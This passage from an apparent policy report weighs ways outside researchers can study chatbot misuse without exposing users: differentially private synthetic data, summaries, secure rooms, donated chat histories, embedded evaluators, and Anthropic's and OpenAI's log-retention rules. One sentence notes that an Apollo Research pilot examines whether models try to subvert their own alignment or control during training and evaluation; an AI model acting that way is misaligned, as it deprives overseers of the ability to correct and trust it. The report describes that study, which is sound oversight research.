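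*Urania* also reports a small attack on both systems. Half of the 200 runs included one sensitive conversation among 100, and the attacker had to identify those runs. The attacker's AUC was 0.58 without differential privacy and 0.53 with it. An AUC from this many runs varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the private system leaked less, although only that system has a proven limit on leakage.

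Clio-style reports are more specific and already in use. Anthropic used a tool of this kind, now called Anthropic Insights, for its 2026 pilot with three outside groups. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* identifies them as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. All the conversations came from consumer plans. Such reports are difficult to account for in a monthly series because they have no epsilon to add to the total.

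### Secure rooms and donated histories

Researchers who need the wording or the order of events could read real conversations in a secure room, one of the options in the CDT proposal. They would work on the developer's or a third party's computers, and staff would check anything the researchers wanted to take out. National statistics offices have long given vetted researchers access to confidential records this way. With remote queries, researchers instead send their code and never see the records.

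The privacy loss arises when results leave the room. Staff usually apply rules such as a minimum group size, which don't measure what several results reveal together. If the developer instead adds noise and tracks the total privacy loss, every study uses some of the budget. Ten studies that each publish one count per month at rho = 0.02 would together reach a rho of 2.4 in a year, as much as ten years of the monthly synthetic series.

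Researchers can also bypass the developer by asking users to export and donate their own chat histories, as in Zaman and Garimella's study. This gives them whole histories, including refusals and what came next. But if 500 of 200,000 users are flagged, a random sample of 1,057 people, the size of that study, would include only two or three of them. People who run scams are also unlikely to volunteer. Donation doesn't add to the privacy loss of users who don't take part, though donors' chats may describe friends or colleagues who never agreed to share anything.

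### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can require redactions in a few categories set in advance, including customer data. The evaluators may therefore come across such data, but the redaction rule doesn't establish that they can search users' conversations.

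OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with four organizations in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control during training, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Neither project studies how the public uses ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears to be much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

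The public learns the evaluators' conclusions but may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions. That report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep useful information from competitors. A report on misuse might need equally extensive redactions to protect users, since even "one user obtained help with a pathogen" is an exact statement about one person.

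The table compares the routes.

| Route | What outsiders learn | Whom they must trust | Effect on the privacy account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly synthetic data | Common topics and styles, in a form they can reuse | The developer's software and accounting | A fixed loss per release |
| Private summaries | Names and approximate sizes of large groups | The developer's software and accounting | A fixed loss per report |
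| Clio-style summaries | More specific descriptions and sizes | The developer, and the model that removes details | An unknown loss |
| Secure room or remote queries | Answers to their own questions | Whoever runs the room or the code | A loss for every published result |
| Donated histories | Complete histories of volunteers | The donors | None for other users, unless donors mention them |
| Embedded evaluators | Expert conclusions | The evaluators, and the company that redacts | None from reading alone, but exact findings have no limit |

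### Logs that nobody keeps

All of these routes except donation work only if the developer has the conversations, and in August 2026 the two leading US companies disagreed about whether to keep business customers' conversations. Since June, Anthropic had required businesses to let it store their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. OpenAI responded in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) by promising eligible business customers that it would continue to delete prompts and responses after processing them.

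Both companies gave the same reason for needing to examine more than one conversation at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an OpenAI manager's example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. OpenAI's proposed system, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for such patterns in data that the customer stores or encrypts. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert.

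The positions have since moved closer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers businesses the option of holding the 30 days of logs in their own cloud accounts, with automated checks and no review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says 30 days is still the default in November, with a temporary exemption for some customers. OpenAI's developer documentation also gives a default of up to 30 days for its programming interface (API), and OpenAI reserves the right to retain particular customers' content if it needs to investigate a severe risk. When the plans were new, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff cannot see.

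A synthetic series can never draw on conversations that the developer didn't store. The developer could still publish a noisy count of alerts from business customers, but it would have no text from which to make synthetic conversations. Consumer chats would remain available, since OpenAI's zero-retention option doesn't cover Free, Plus, Go or Pro users. Researchers would therefore see household scams more clearly than attacks run through a company's stolen credentials, a gap that Anthropic's pilot also had. Anthropic gives such attacks as a reason for monitoring business traffic.

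Even with a 30-day retention limit, a developer that starts on January's release on 1 February has already lost the conversations of 1 January, so it would have to use shorter periods or process conversations as they arrive. It could not use three-month windows or a growing archive. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, but a later release from it would show only what Anthropic's classifiers recognized at the time.

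Keeping logs longer for research creates its own privacy risk. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. Differential privacy protects the published data but not the stored originals if a court or a hacker obtains them.

### Wide access or close access

The best argument for synthetic releases is that adding users causes no further privacy loss, so nobody has to be vetted. A student without a reputation or a contract can download the same data as a well-known institute, and the developer can't turn away a critic. A published dataset also remains available after the developer deletes the real logs. If researchers first recognize a scam in May, they can still look for it in January's synthetic conversations, provided enough people were already using it then for it to appear.

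Controlled access is better for studying misuse by very few people. In the earlier sabotage example, suppose a classifier flags the eight users along with 100 innocent people. Evaluators with access to the logs could read all 108 accounts, find the eight, and see what each tried after a refusal. The 100 innocent people would lose their privacy to a handful of readers, who would be bound by contracts but could still copy or leak what they read. Publishing the same conversations would be a much greater intrusion.

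The better route therefore depends heavily on how many people share the behavior. For common fraud, researchers could answer most questions with a noisy count and synthetic examples, so letting outsiders read private chats is hard to justify.

The two approaches can also support each other. The users missing from Facebook's data went unnoticed because outsiders could not compare the data with the original records. An embedded evaluator could make that comparison, check the privacy software and add the test users that an audit needs. Publishing the evaluator's conclusions would reveal a little about the logs, so the developer would have to reserve some of the privacy budget for them.
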